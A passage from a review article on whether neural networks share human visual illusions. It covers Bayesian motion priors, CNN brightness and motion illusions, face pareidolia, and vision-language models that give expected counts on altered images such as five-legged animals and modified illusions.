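Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026), in *MAME*, also found a mismatch in early processing, using a robust ResNet-50. They altered a photograph along directions defined by the network's layers and adjusted the size of the change until people could barely tell the two versions apart. People were less sensitive to changes based on the network's early features than to those based on its late ones. This comparison depends on how the researchers scaled changes in different layers, and it measures whether people can tell two pictures apart, not what they call them.

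### Why an attack can transfer when boundaries differ

Adversarial training directly constrains a network's answers only near its training images. On an ImageNet image, the largest change within an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 6, which is about a twentieth of the distance between two typical images. Farther away, adversarial training does not directly constrain where one category ends and another begins.

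An attacker who follows a robust network's gradient tends to add features that people also respond to, and can keep strengthening them well beyond the perturbation limit used in training. The network and people both eventually change their answers, though not necessarily at the same point.

A researcher searching for disagreement looks for mixtures of evidence that two networks weigh differently, such as the bird-shaped picture with a dog's texture, rather than simply adding evidence for one animal. If shape and texture varied independently and followed normal distributions, the person and the network in that example would agree on about 70% of pictures, but a search could still find as many disagreements as the researcher wanted.

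The two experiments' results may also differ partly because their networks had different types of adversarial training. Gaziv and colleagues changed people's answers using networks trained with ℓ2 budgets, whereas the four networks compared on controversial stimuli were trained with ℓ∞ budgets. Neither experiment tested both types, so neither shows how well the ℓ2-trained networks would predict people's choices on controversial stimuli.

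## Human illusions and networks that reproduce them

People also make systematic errors on pictures that were not designed to fool a network. An influential explanation, which goes back to the nineteenth-century scientist Hermann von Helmholtz, is that the light reaching the eye is noisy and usually fits several possible scenes, so the visual system settles on the scene that past experience makes most likely. This guess is usually right, but an illusion occurs when a picture breaks an expectation that normally holds. If this explanation is correct, a network trained on ordinary photographs or videos might learn some of the same expectations and make some of the same errors.

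### A prior for slow motion

Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002), in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, turned Helmholtz's idea into a model of how people judge motion. They assumed that measurements of motion contain normally distributed noise and that slow movement is more common than fast. The second assumption is a prior in the strict Bayesian sense, a normal distribution of velocities centred on zero.

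For stripes that move along a known line, Bayes' rule gives the most probable speed as

v̂ = v × σₚ² / (σₚ² + s²)

Here v is the measured speed, σₚ is the standard deviation of the prior, and s is the standard deviation of the measurement noise. The fraction is always below 1, so the estimate is slower than the measurement. Lower contrast slows the estimate further. In a faint pattern, brightness changes little from one point to the next, so the same noise in brightness leaves the speed more uncertain. In the model, halving the contrast doubles s.

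In a hypothetical example, stripes move at 5 degrees of visual angle per second, σₚ is 4, and s is 1 at full contrast.

| Contrast | Noise (s) | Weight on the measurement | Estimated speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | 0.94 | 4.7 |
| Half | 2 | 0.80 | 4.0 |
| Quarter | 4 | 0.50 | 2.5 |

The prior is the same in every row, but it has more influence on the estimate when the measurement is less certain. People do judge faint patterns to be slower than bold ones, and Weiss and colleagues suggest that this may be why drivers speed up in fog.

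The same prior can change the direction in which a shape seems to move. From a straight edge, an observer can see only the part of the motion at right angles to the edge, and needs edges at two angles to work out the rest. A narrow rhombus moving horizontally appears to move horizontally at high contrast but diagonally at low contrast, while a fat rhombus appears to move horizontally at both.

Suppose a narrow rhombus moves horizontally, and the perpendiculars to its edges point 40 and 50 degrees above the horizontal. Both edges give good information about motion along the 45-degree diagonal and very little about motion across it. With a suitable noise level, the model's estimate at high contrast is only 2 degrees from horizontal. At a tenth of that contrast, the prior removes about 87% of the motion across the diagonal but only 5% of the motion along it, so the estimate tilts to 37 degrees.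 If the edges meet at right angles, the prior shrinks both components equally and the estimate stays horizontal.

Weiss and colleagues asked three people to report the direction in which rhombuses, ranging from thin to fat, appeared to move, and the model fitted their answers closely. Its one free parameter is the ratio of the noise to the width of the prior, and no value of it makes the model predict more accurate answers for thin rhombuses than for fat ones. The model also reproduced the direction of errors in several published experiments, which earlier researchers had explained with different rules for different patterns. In a commentary on the paper, Geisler took this to suggest that human vision may be closer to optimal than researchers had believed.

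The estimates are optimal only if the prior matches how things really move, and Weiss and colleagues assumed the prior instead of measuring it. They also set the free parameter by hand for each experiment. The model fitted one result poorly. When people compare two patterns, the difference in apparent speed depends almost entirely on the ratio of their contrasts, but the model predicts that the overall contrast matters too. Adding a curve relating physical to perceived contrast improved the fit. As a stricter test, the researchers proposed checking whether the people who most underestimate the speed of faint patterns also make the largest errors of direction, as they should if each person has a fixed noise-to-prior ratio.

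In this simple model, the prior can only pull estimates towards common values, but people's estimates are sometimes biased away from them. *Attractive and Repulsive Perceptual Biases Naturally Emerge in Generative Adversarial Inference* (2025) reports both kinds of bias in a single network. Its "adversarial" training is a contest between networks, unrelated to training on adversarial inputs. The network learned both an efficient code for its inputs and behaviour consistent with Bayes' rule, so explaining human biases may require describing how the senses encode information as well as a prior.

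### Size illusions and competing explanations

Three classic figures make people misjudge size:

- In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines have the same length. The line with fins that spread outwards from its ends looks longer than the line with fins that fold back over it like arrowheads.
- In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two discs are the same size. The one among small discs looks larger than the one among large discs.
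- In the Ponzo illusion, two equal horizontal bars lie across a pair of converging lines. The bar nearer the point where the lines would meet looks longer.

Learned expectations can plausibly explain the Ponzo illusion. Converging lines in a photograph are often parallel edges that recede into the distance, like railway tracks. A bar further along the tracks would have to be larger to produce an image of the same size. A similar explanation of the Müller-Lyer illusion is that viewers interpret the fins as the corners of rooms and buildings. However, the illusion also occurs when circles replace the fins, and circles don't look like corners. The cause of the Ebbinghaus illusion remains disputed, and proposed explanations include comparison with the neighbouring discs and interactions between nearby outlines.

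Other illusions may come from interactions between cells early in the visual system. In the Hermann grid, white lines cross on a black background and people see grey smudges at the crossings. The textbook explanation is lateral inhibition, in which cells that respond to light suppress their neighbours. A crossing has white on four sides, so the cells there receive more suppression than cells along a line. This explanation does not involve expectations about objects or scenes.

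The neural and Bayesian explanations can both be right about the same illusion, because the neural one describes how the visual system computes an answer and the Bayesian one describes why that computation is useful. Suppression between neighbouring cells might be an adaptation to the fact that neighbouring points in photographs and natural scenes usually have similar brightness. It is harder to show that a particular expectation causes a particular illusion.

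### Brightness and colour in small networks

A grey square looks lighter on a black background than on a white one. Its apparent shade shifts away from that of the background, which vision scientists call contrast. In other patterns, the target's apparent shade shifts towards that of its surroundings, which they call assimilation. Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2018), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Deceived by Visual Illusions*, tested for both effects in small networks that clean up photographs. One network removed noise, one removed blur, and one corrected for the colour of the light. Each had a single hidden layer and output a new picture, so the researchers could see whether it had made the target lighter or darker.

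There is a mathematical reason to expect illusions in a denoiser. The best linear denoiser breaks a picture into spatial frequencies and multiplies each one by

P / (P + N)

where P is the typical power of that frequency in photographs and N is the power of the noise. This has the same form as the weight in the slow-motion model. The photographs supply the prior, and the filter suppresses frequencies that are weak in photographs because they are more likely to be noise. If the network treats a test pattern as a noisy photograph, it will alter the pattern even though it contains no noise.

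In four of five grey illusions, the denoising network shifted the targets in the direction that people see. The deblurring network also matched people on four and the colour-correcting network on three, but both reversed the dungeon illusion, an example of assimilation in which large squares lie behind a grid. The denoising network's match on this illusion disappeared when the squares grew from 4 to 8 pixels, much as the illusion weakens in people when the pattern gets coarser. But the match also weakened when the pattern became finer, which strengthens the illusion in people.

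Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2019), in *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks*, repeated the tests on grey and coloured versions of the five illusions, using six networks with two or four hidden layers. The networks shifted the target in the same direction as human perception in about 80% of cases. Random shifts would match in about half, since the target can only move one way or the other. The six networks also had similar designs and tasks, so their results are not independent.

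The researchers then used a stricter test, colour matching, which vision scientists also use with people. An observer sees a coloured patch on a coloured background and adjusts a second patch on a neutral background until the two look the same. For a network, a computer searches for the second patch that produces the same response as the first. The result is on the same scale as human answers, and it doesn't rely on the assumption that the network's output picture shows what it "sees".

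People's matches shifted away from the background colour, but those of all six networks shifted towards it. The shifts in the four-layer networks were about as large as those in people. A network's illusion can therefore be as large as the human one but in the opposite direction, and there was little sign of this in the earlier agreement of 80%.

A linear approximation explains the reversal. It accounted for about 94 to 95% of the small networks' response, and it acts largely as a blur within each colour channel. Suppose a patch with a red value of 0.5 sits on a background with a red value of 1, and blurring makes the output 90% patch and 10% background. The patch's red value rises to 0.55, closer to the background's, whereas people see the patch as less red.

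The approximation also showed that the networks, like human vision, had learned to separate brightness from two colour contrasts, roughly red–green and yellow–blue, and to filter fine detail differently in each. Training on photographs was enough to produce these properties, although the training objective didn't include them. Learning a simple restoration task from photographs can therefore produce illusions, but human illusions may come from a different computation.

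Better denoising did not make the networks' illusions more like human ones. A 17-layer denoiser left 2% error on noisy photographs, compared with 10 to 11% for the smaller networks, but it barely altered the illusion pictures. Gomez-Villa and colleagues suggest that it detected no noise in them to remove, and that a network with so many layers is a poor model of early vision. A more direct test of the statistical explanation would train networks of the same design on the same task, using pictures with different statistics, and check whether their illusions differ as predicted.

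### The scintillating grid

The scintillating grid has white dots at the crossings of grey lines on a black background. People see black spots flicker inside the white dots. In *ImageNet-trained Deep Neural Network Exhibits Illusion-like Response to the Scintillating Grid* (2019), Sun and Dekel looked for a similar effect in VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier. They raised the dots' whiteness from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and measured how much the network's final response differed from its response to the same grid with black dots.

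If the network responded only to the physical change, the difference should grow as the dots got whiter. Instead, it grew until whiteness reached 0.55 and then fell. An earlier experiment with eight people had found that the illusion began at about 0.60. When Sun and Dekel removed the lines, which also removes the illusion for people, the difference kept growing as the dots got whiter. They conclude that the drop may correspond to the illusion, since white dots that look partly black should produce a response closer to the one black dots produce.

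A simpler explanation may be that a grid with white dots resembles a grid with black dots more than either resembles a grid with no visible dots. The lines had a whiteness of 0.5, so the dots nearly vanished into them at about the dot whiteness where the difference peaked. Removing the lines does not rule this out, because it also removes the grey that hides the dots. Sun and Dekel drew a border around each dot to keep its shape visible, but the border was one pixel wide before they shrank the pictures to less than a third of their width. Changing the grey of the lines would help to separate the explanations, especially if the peak followed the lines and the illusion in people did not.

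Sun and Dekel found a much weaker effect in ResNet, another image classifier. In VGG-19 the effect arose in late layers, whereas most theories of the human illusion place its cause in the retina or the first visual area of the brain. So even if VGG-19's response corresponds to the illusion, it probably arises differently.

### Rotating snakes

In Akiyoshi Kitaoka's rotating snakes illusion, coloured rings in a still picture seem to turn. In *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction*, Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues (2018) tested the illusion on PredNet, a network that predicts the next frame of a video. Its design follows predictive coding, a theory in which higher levels of the brain predict the activity of lower levels, and the lower levels send back only the errors. The researchers trained it on about five hours of video from cameras that visitors to Disney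 World wore on their caps.

They then gave PredNet 20 identical frames of a ring and had it predict the frames that would follow. Using a standard method for measuring motion between two frames, they found that the predicted ring turned in the direction people see. With four rings in one picture, some turned clockwise and others anticlockwise, again as people see them. Control pictures with the same shapes and colours, which look still to people, produced very little motion, so it is unlikely that the network simply adds rotation to anything round.

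The effect appeared only after about 400,000 training frames, whereas PredNet could predict the turning of a real propeller after about 40,000. Between 100,000 and 300,000 frames, the predictions for the ring showed a drift in one direction that the researchers could not explain. In a follow-up with 1,500 images, *Motion illusion-like patterns extracted from photo and art images* (Kobayashi, Kitaoka and colleagues, 2022) found that networks of this type clearly separated a group of motion illusions from other pictures.

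A much simpler model reproduces the same illusion without any learning. *The Rotating Snakes Illusion Is a Straightforward Consequence of Nonlinearity* (Bach and Atala-Gérard, 2020) uses standard motion detectors, which compare the brightness of two neighbouring points at two moments. A function compresses large values in each detector's output, and the model then adds the results.

A grey version of the pattern shows why this works. Its stripes have brightness 0, 0.05, 1 and 0.5, before returning to 0. Brightness therefore rises in one tiny step and one large step, then falls in two equal steps. If the pattern suddenly appears on a background of 0.5, the four detectors give −0.025, −0.475, 0.25 and 0.25, which add up to zero. Compressing each output by taking the square root of its size and keeping its sign gives −0.16, −0.69, 0.50 and 0.50. These add up to 0.15, which signals motion. With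 greys of 0.25 and 0.75 instead of 0.05 and 0.5, the rises and falls match, and the sum stays at zero.

The model also predicts that some combinations of greys will reverse the motion, as happens in people, but it wrongly predicts that the reversed illusion is as strong as the normal one. It was the fifth model of the illusion, so PredNet's success does not establish that prediction causes the illusion.

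The viewing conditions are another reason for caution. Bach and Atala-Gérard note that people need eye movements, or at least the sudden appearance of the pattern, to see the snakes turn. The detectors in their model give no output while a picture stays still. PredNet predicted rotation after 20 identical frames, so it may produce the illusion through a different mechanism than people do. Showing PredNet the combinations of greys that reverse the motion for people would test the resemblance further.

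### Illusions that networks design

A network might respond to known illusions by coincidence. Using it to design new illusions for people is a harder test, because researchers cannot choose the network after seeing how people respond. This test resembles a transfer attack with people as the target.

*Fooling You, Fooling Me*, in Communications of the ACM, describes an experiment by Lana Sinapayen and Eiji Watanabe. A program generated intricate patterns. A network trained to predict video frames scored each pattern by the motion it predicted, and the program used the scores to improve the next patterns. One version of the network was trained on colour video and another on the same video in greyscale. Neither was trained on illusions.

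A few people viewed the resulting patterns and saw motion in some but not others. The grey patterns generally worked better than the coloured ones, and colour illusions designed by people tended to be stronger than those generated with the network. Several of the patterns resembled illusions that people had discovered decades earlier. The successes suggest that people and the network are sensitive to some of the same patterns, but the test was too small to reliably estimate how often the generated patterns work. A larger test would mix patterns with high and low scores and ask people who do not know the scores to rate the motion.

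Image generators can also produce illusions. Andrew Owens and colleagues used a diffusion model to make pictures that satisfy two text prompts, one for the picture as it is and another for the same picture turned over, rotated or rearranged. At each step they combined the model's noise estimates for the two. The resulting pictures show different things in different orientations, and the illusion depends on people recognising both subjects. Gomez-Villa and colleagues later found that a diffusion model's internal code reflects some brightness and colour illusions as people see them, and used this to generate new examples. Gomez-Villa told Communications of the ACM that discovering a new type of illusion is harder than making new examples of a known one.

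### Faces in objects

People often see faces in objects such as electrical sockets, an effect called face pareidolia. *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks* (Gupta and Dobs, 2025) examines what kind of training might produce it. Gupta and Dobs trained five networks of the same design on different tasks, drawing on one collection of faces and objects. "Identification" meant telling individual faces apart, and "detection" meant putting all faces, or all objects, into one class.

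Gupta and Dobs compared the networks with magnetic recordings of brain activity from 22 people viewing 32 real faces, 32 objects that look like faces, and 32 similar objects that do not. They measured how similar the responses to each pair of pictures were, in the brain and in each network, and correlated the brain's similarities with each network's. They also covered parts of the face-like objects to find which regions made a network more likely to classify them as faces.

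| Training task | Peak correlation with the brain | Share of the eye region that supported "face" |
|---|---|---|
| Face identification and object categories | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| Object categories only | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| Object categories and face detection | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Face identification only | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| Face identification and object detection | 0.07 | 0.48 |

Networks that learned object categories matched the brain better, and only the network that learned both object categories and individual faces relied strongly on the "eyes", as people do. Networks with the same design can therefore acquire different illusions from different tasks, so a match with people depends on the training task as well as the pictures a network has seen.

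The network most like people differs between the two measures, since learning to identify faces did not improve the match with the brain. That match covers all 96 pictures, and only a small part of it came from face-like objects resembling real faces. In the brain, these objects' resemblance to faces peaked at 165 milliseconds and their resemblance to ordinary objects at 255, whereas in the networks both peaked at about the same layers. Gupta and Dobs suggest that feedback in the brain may produce the later peak. Their networks had no feedback, so the results indicate that a face-like response to objects may not require it, but they do not show that the human brain produces this response without feedback.

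### Size and contour illusions in object classifiers

An object classifier, unlike a vision-language model, cannot be asked which of two lines looks longer, so Jang and Sinha (2025), in *Do deep neural networks perceive contextual visual illusions?*, examined the internal activity of networks trained on ImageNet. They used the Müller-Lyer, Ebbinghaus and Ponzo figures, along with the Delboeuf illusion, in which a ring around a disc changes its apparent size. Responses at the target's location followed its physical size and were unaffected by its surroundings. But when the researchers decoded size from the whole pattern of activity in a layer, the estimates from deeper layers had errors like those people make. They presented these results on a conference poster and describe them as preliminary.

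Units in deeper layers respond to larger areas of the picture, which could produce some of these errors without any learned expectation about depth or context. Outward fins make the whole Müller-Lyer figure longer, so a decoder that mixes the line with its fins would overestimate the line's length, as people do. The same mixing would make the central Ebbinghaus disc seem larger among large discs, whereas people see it as smaller. Matching the human error on Ebbinghaus is therefore better evidence of a learned expectation than matching it on Müller-Lyer.

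Networks have had more trouble with illusory contours. The Kanizsa square consists of four black discs, each with a quarter missing, placed so that the gaps form the corners of a square. People see a white square whose sharp edges continue across the blank paper between the discs. In *Deep Convolutional Networks do not Perceive Illusory Contours* (2018), Baker, Erlikhman and colleagues retrained the last layer of an image classifier to tell fat shapes of this kind from thin ones. They used a method that identifies which pixels influence an observer's answers. Pixels along the illusory edges influence people's answers but did not influence the network's, which depended on the orientation of the discs.

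*Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure* (2019) argues that the conclusion of Baker and colleagues is too strong, because a network could complete a shape internally without using the completed edge in its answer. It looked for completion in the network's internal responses to aligned and disordered fragments. *Predictive coding feedback results in perceived illusory contours* (2021) counters that similar internal responses are only indirect evidence, because they do not show which features the pictures share. It reports illusory contours in a network with predictive feedback. *A biological vision inspired framework for machine perception* (2025) still describes a significant gap between networks and people on such figures.

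In *Generative perceptual inference in deep neural network models of object recognition*, Toosi and Miller (2024) ran the Kanizsa picture through a robust ResNet-50, calculated an error, and sent it backwards through the network, as an attacker does to find a perturbation. They used the error to adjust the activity of the early layers and left the weights unchanged. After repeated updates, edge-like patterns appeared where people see the white square.

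According to *Illusions as Features*, the errors in a robust network approximate the gradient of log p(x | y), the direction in which a picture x becomes more probable given an interpretation y. The updates would then move the network's activity towards pictures that its training makes likely. A test with Rubin's vase, which people can see as a vase or as two faces, supports this. A ResNet-50 trained on objects produced vase-like patterns, and one trained on faces produced face-like ones. Both networks had the same design and were tested with the same procedure, so the difference must come from the training data or task.

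Toosi and Miller, in *Generative Inference*, show further examples, including neon colour spreading, in which colour seems to leak into blank areas. A viewer has to judge these examples by eye, and the network's ordinary forward pass does not produce them. The network's gradients might also add edges between any shapes that lie close together. Turning the discs of the Kanizsa figure so that their gaps face outwards would test this, because people then no longer see a square.

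## Vision-language models that answer from expectation

Many vision-language models answer "four" when shown a picture of a five-legged dog and asked how many legs it has. Researchers test for such errors with counterfactual images, which show something familiar with one detail changed so that the usual answer is false.

### Building a counterfactual image

The builder starts with a subject with a well-known number or property, such as the three stripes of the Adidas logo, and checks that the model gives the usual answer for an ordinary picture of it. The builder then changes one detail that anyone can verify, for example by adding a fourth stripe, and asks a neutral question, such as how many stripes the logo has.

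This requires no gradients, weights or hidden perturbation, and the builder can predict the likely wrong answer, "three", before running the test. Unlike a small perturbation, the edit changes the right answer, and the model errs by giving the same answer as before.

Knowing the likely error in advance also helps to identify its cause. If a model answers from expectation, its wrong answers should concentrate on the usual number, rather than spread over several numbers as they should if it just counts badly.

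Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) built 1,392 test images this way for *Vision Language Models Are Biased*. For the animals, one model listed 100 well-known species, and an image generator drew each one and then added a leg. People discarded unclear pictures, which left 68 five-legged mammals and 23 three-legged birds. Ordinary programs drew the altered flags and game boards. The image generators were also biased toward familiar designs, and one of them often drew the usual four rings when the researchers asked for an Audi with five.

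### Counting tests

Vo and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five correctly answered every counting question about the unaltered subjects. The table gives their average results on the altered ones.

| What the model had to count | Correct answers (%) | Expected wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Legs of an animal with one extra | 2.1 | 94.1 |
| Parts of an altered logo | 6.1 | 93.0 |
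| Stars or stripes of an altered flag | 9.3 | 88.9 |
| Chess pieces, with one removed or replaced | 26.3 | 67.9 |
| Rows or columns of an altered game board | 2.3 | 93.5 |
| Marks in the odd cell of a patterned grid | 22.4 | 43.5 |

The patterned grids test whether models answer from an expectation set by the picture itself. Vo and colleagues invented the patterns, so no model could have memorised them. A model that relies on the pattern would wrongly give the number that fits the surrounding cells. Models gave that number in more than 40% of cases, though less often than they gave the usual answer for familiar subjects.

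The game boards are weaker evidence than the animals, whose three or five legs should be much easier to count than the lines on a board. A standard Go board has 19 lines each way, and a model that can't count 18 or 20 lines may answer 19 because it has no better guess. A correct answer on a standard board doesn't show that the model can count the lines, since it could have recalled the number.

People can count the legs if they have time. Vo and colleagues showed pictures of the animals to 78 people, who chose from several answers. Those who saw each picture for two seconds answered correctly for 94% of the altered animals. Those who saw it for a fifth of a second answered correctly for only 50%, and gave the usual number 34% of the time. Expectation therefore seems to influence people's answers too when they get only a glimpse.

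In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) tried to separate more carefully the errors caused by expectation from those caused by poor counting. They made 554 pairs of pictures, each with an ordinary version and one with an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. They kept most counts small and checked every picture by hand. The 16 models they tested chose from four answers, with reasoning switched off in the main test.

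Average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the ordinary pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones. The models chose the usual count for 39.1% of the altered pictures and another wrong count for 11.4%, so the usual count made up 77% of their errors. It would have made up about a third if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. When models had to produce the number themselves, accuracy on altered pictures was 46.8%, so the answer options were not the main cause of the errors.

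People scored 98.9% on the ordinary pictures and 97.5% on the altered ones. These figures come from the majority answer of 25 people per picture, so a typical individual was probably less accurate. The 48-point gap on the altered pictures is still far too large for voting alone to explain.

Models were more likely to miss a removed part than an added one. They gave the usual count for 64 to 67% of pictures with parts missing, such as a three-legged animal, and for 22 to 36% of pictures with parts added. Accuracy also varied by subject, from 20% on altered insects and other bugs to 82% on altered buildings. An overall score therefore depends heavily on the choice of subjects, which may help explain why Alzahrani and colleagues report much higher accuracy than Vo and colleagues.

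### Newer and larger models

Vo and colleagues later tested GPT-5 and Grok 4. Across the seven tasks (the six in the table and a set of illusions), GPT-5 averaged 30.7% and Grok 4 averaged 17.7%, compared with 20.3% for o4-mini, the best of the original five models. Nearly all of GPT-5's advantage on familiar subjects came from a few tasks. It answered 84.7% of the chess questions correctly but only 4.8% of the questions about legs.

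Alzahrani and colleagues tested two closed models in 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy of any model tested on ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but only 47.5% on altered ones. Both closed models scored below the open-weight Gemma 4 31B on the altered pictures, where it reached 64.6%. The closed models answered without reasoning first, so these results may understate what they can do in ordinary use.

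The effect of model size is inconsistent. Vo and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL gave the expected wrong answer 52.6% of the time with 7 billion parameters and 67.9% with 72 billion. Alzahrani and colleagues found the opposite trend in most of the model families they tested, with Gemma 3 as the exception. A larger model may have a stronger prior for the usual answer but also process the image more accurately, and which effect is stronger could differ between families.

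### Altered illusions

Classic illusions are convenient for testing whether a model answers from expectation because their usual answers are well known. The usual answer for the Ebbinghaus illusion is that the two discs are the same size. A model can give the correct answer by recognising the figure, without comparing the discs. To check for this, a researcher changes one disc so that the sizes really differ and asks the same question.

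Vo and colleagues tested models on original and altered versions of six illusions. They write that models gave the well-known but false answer 78% of the time, but their detailed results show that 78.0% was the accuracy on the unaltered illusions. On the altered ones, the models were right 23.7% of the time, so they gave the false answer about 76% of the time. The headline average accuracy of 17.05% across all seven tasks also includes the unaltered illusions. Without them, it would be about 13%.

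Accuracy alone does not show how little the models distinguished the two versions. The table shows how often each model gave the answer that is right for the altered version, such as "the discs differ". A model that compared the discs would give that answer rarely on the original illusions and often on the altered ones.

| Model | On original illusions (%) | On altered illusions (%) |
|---|---|---|
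| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.8 | 26.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57.3 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| o3 | 8.3 | 9.1 |
| o4-mini | 9.6 | 12.1 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the exception, with 65.9% accuracy on the altered illusions and only 42.7% on the originals. It differed from the other models mainly in its default, which was to report a difference whether or not there was one. It did so almost as often on the originals as on the altered versions, with a gap of under 9 points, so its higher accuracy on the altered versions is not good evidence that it relied more on the images. A person who falls for the original illusion would also report a difference, but so would a model that treats the question as a trick, so the result doesn't show that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was subject to the illusion.

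### Separating seeing from recalling

A model may answer wrongly on an altered illusion for at least two reasons. It may fail to detect the alteration, or it may detect it and still give the usual answer. Varying the size of the alteration can help distinguish these cases.

An observer that follows Bayes' rule weighs its expectation against the picture. Suppose its prior odds are 1,000 to 1 that the discs are equal. If a small difference makes the picture 100 times as probable under "different" as under "equal", the odds are still 10 to 1 for "equal". If a larger difference makes it 10,000 times as probable, the odds become 10 to 1 for "different". This observer changes its answer once the difference is large enough, while one that only recalls the usual answer never does. Without the familiar pattern around the discs, the prior is weaker, so the answer should change at a smaller difference.

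*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces VI-Probe, a test based on this idea. It covers 27 illusions, with ten strengths of change for each picture. Every picture also has a control version without the pattern that causes the illusion, such as the two central discs without the discs around them. The researchers asked each model whether the targets were the same and, separately, whether they were different. They counted a model as correct only if it got both questions right, so it could not score well by always saying "yes".

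They summarised each model with a ratio, R:

R = |accuracy on original illusions − accuracy on altered illusions| / |accuracy on original controls − accuracy on altered controls|

The table shows five of the 15 models, with accuracy averaged over all ten strengths of change.

| Model | Original illusion (%) | Altered illusion (%) | Original control (%) | Altered control (%) | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
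| GPT-5 | 91.7 | 4.5 | 96.6 | 52.2 | 1.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.5 | 20.9 | 92.1 | 50.2 | 1.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9 | 27.6 | 89.0 | 49.2 | 1.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5 | 50.7 | 83.8 | 61.6 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.4 | 14.1 | 74.5 | 10.7 | 0.13 |

The results for GPT-5 are good evidence of recall. It detected the difference in 52% of the altered controls but in fewer than 5% of the altered illusions. The difference between the targets was matched across the controls and illusions, so the familiar pattern must have reduced its accuracy. Poor perception alone would not explain this, although GPT-5 also missed many differences in the controls, which lacked the pattern.

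Sun and colleagues use R to infer why models fail. They interpret a value well above 1 as memory overriding the picture, a value near 1 as competition between memory and perception, and a value below 1 as weak vision. R can't distinguish causes this finely. Claude Haiku 4.5 has a low R because its accuracy was similar on original and altered illusions, which Sun and colleagues take as a sign that it relied on the picture. But a model that chose "same" or "different" at random, and then answered the opposite question consistently, would also have similar accuracy on both, at 50%.

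Claude Opus 4.1 is also hard to classify. The illusion pattern lowered its accuracy by about 21 points on the originals and about 22 on the altered pictures. A memorised answer should help on the originals and hurt on the altered pictures, so the similar losses could instead mean that the model has trouble comparing shapes in a cluttered picture.

The results at individual strengths are less clear than the averages. GPT-5's accuracy on altered illusions stayed between 0 and 5% as the change grew, as expected if it only recalled the answer. However, its reported accuracy on the controls fell from 70% to 25%, although a larger difference should be easier to detect. Sun and colleagues also describe a constant gap of about 62 points between the two curves, which does not fit these figures. The averages in the table are therefore better evidence of recall than the curves.

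### The habit of answering "yes"

A competition at CVPR 2026, a computer-vision conference, used altered illusions from VI-Probe but asked each question in only one form. *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (Wang and Wang, 2026) describes an entry built on Google's Gemini Flash models. Without tools, the models said the illusion held whether or not it did. The paper reports near-perfect accuracy on the original pictures and accuracy well below chance on the altered ones, but gives no figures.

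In this competition, the right answer was "yes" for every original illusion and "no" for every altered one. A model that tends to say "yes" to any question would therefore show the same pattern as one that relies on knowledge of illusions. Alzahrani and colleagues left yes/no questions out of their test because vision-language models are known to favour "yes". This tendency can't explain GPT-5's results on VI-Probe, because "yes" is the wrong answer to one of the two opposite questions.

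Wang and Wang suggest that the bias comes from the training data. Nearly all pictures of illusions on the internet are genuine, so a model could learn that anything resembling the Ebbinghaus figure contains equal discs. This explanation is plausible but untested. Researchers could test it by training a model on equal numbers of genuine and altered illusions, then checking whether it also improves on types of illusion absent from the training set.

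### Where the failure arises

In a typical vision-language model, an image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, a small projection layer converts them into a form the language model accepts, and the language model produces the answer. If the picture shows an animal with five legs, information about the fifth leg could be lost in the encoder or the projection layer, or it could reach the language model and have no effect on the answer.

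Vo and colleagues looked for the leg count in the internal activity of LLaVA-OneVision, an open model, using a small version whose language model has half a billion parameters. They trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to tell four-legged from five-legged mammals based on the activity at each stage of the model. They did the same for pictures of four or five plain rectangles, which show no familiar subject.

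| Source of the answer | Four or five legs (% correct) | Four or five rectangles (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the encoder's output | 95.3 | 99.4 |
| Probe after the projection | 91.2 | 98.4 |
| Probe on the language model's last layer | 89.1 | 100.0 |
| The model's own answer | 49.7 | 65.5 |

The model answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals, although a probe on its last layer could still distinguish most of them from four-legged ones. Vo and colleagues conclude that the encoder detects the extra leg and that the language model overrides it.

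However, the model was wrong about a third of the rectangles, even though the probes were almost perfect and there was no usual answer to recall. Part of its trouble is therefore in turning information into an answer, and the familiar animal makes this worse.

The probes may also have used something other than the legs. The image generator made each five-legged picture by editing a four-legged one, which could leave faint traces that a probe can learn. A useful control would be to edit the four-legged pictures too, for example by redrawing a leg without adding one, and see whether the probe still worked.

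Other experiments suggest that recognising the subject triggers the usual answer. Alzahrani and colleagues replaced names in the questions with general words, such as "animal" for "parrot", and the results hardly changed. They also blurred everything in the picture except the parts to be counted, which raised accuracy on altered pictures by 4.3 points and reduced usual answers by 4.8 points. The effect was modest, perhaps because a feather or a hoof is often enough to identify the animal.

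Vo and colleagues found a larger effect when they removed or replaced the background. Average accuracy rose from 17.1% to 38.1%, and expected wrong answers fell from 75.7% to 35.1%. For flags and boards, however, they sometimes redrew the picture so that it looked little like the original, which may also have made counting easier.

Naming the subject in the question can still affect the answer when the model is less confident about the subject. In Vo and colleagues' tests, naming it made no difference to leg counting but cut o4-mini's accuracy on chess pieces from 44.1% to 15.6%.

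Alzahrani and colleagues found that models attend less to the counted parts when they give the usual count, and that strengthening this attention inside the model reduces the bias. Attention here is the weight the model gives to each part of the picture as it produces its answer. Attending to the right parts does not always lead to the right count, though. In an example from Vo and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave high weight to all five rings of an altered Audi logo and still answered "four".

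### Familiar puzzles with one condition changed

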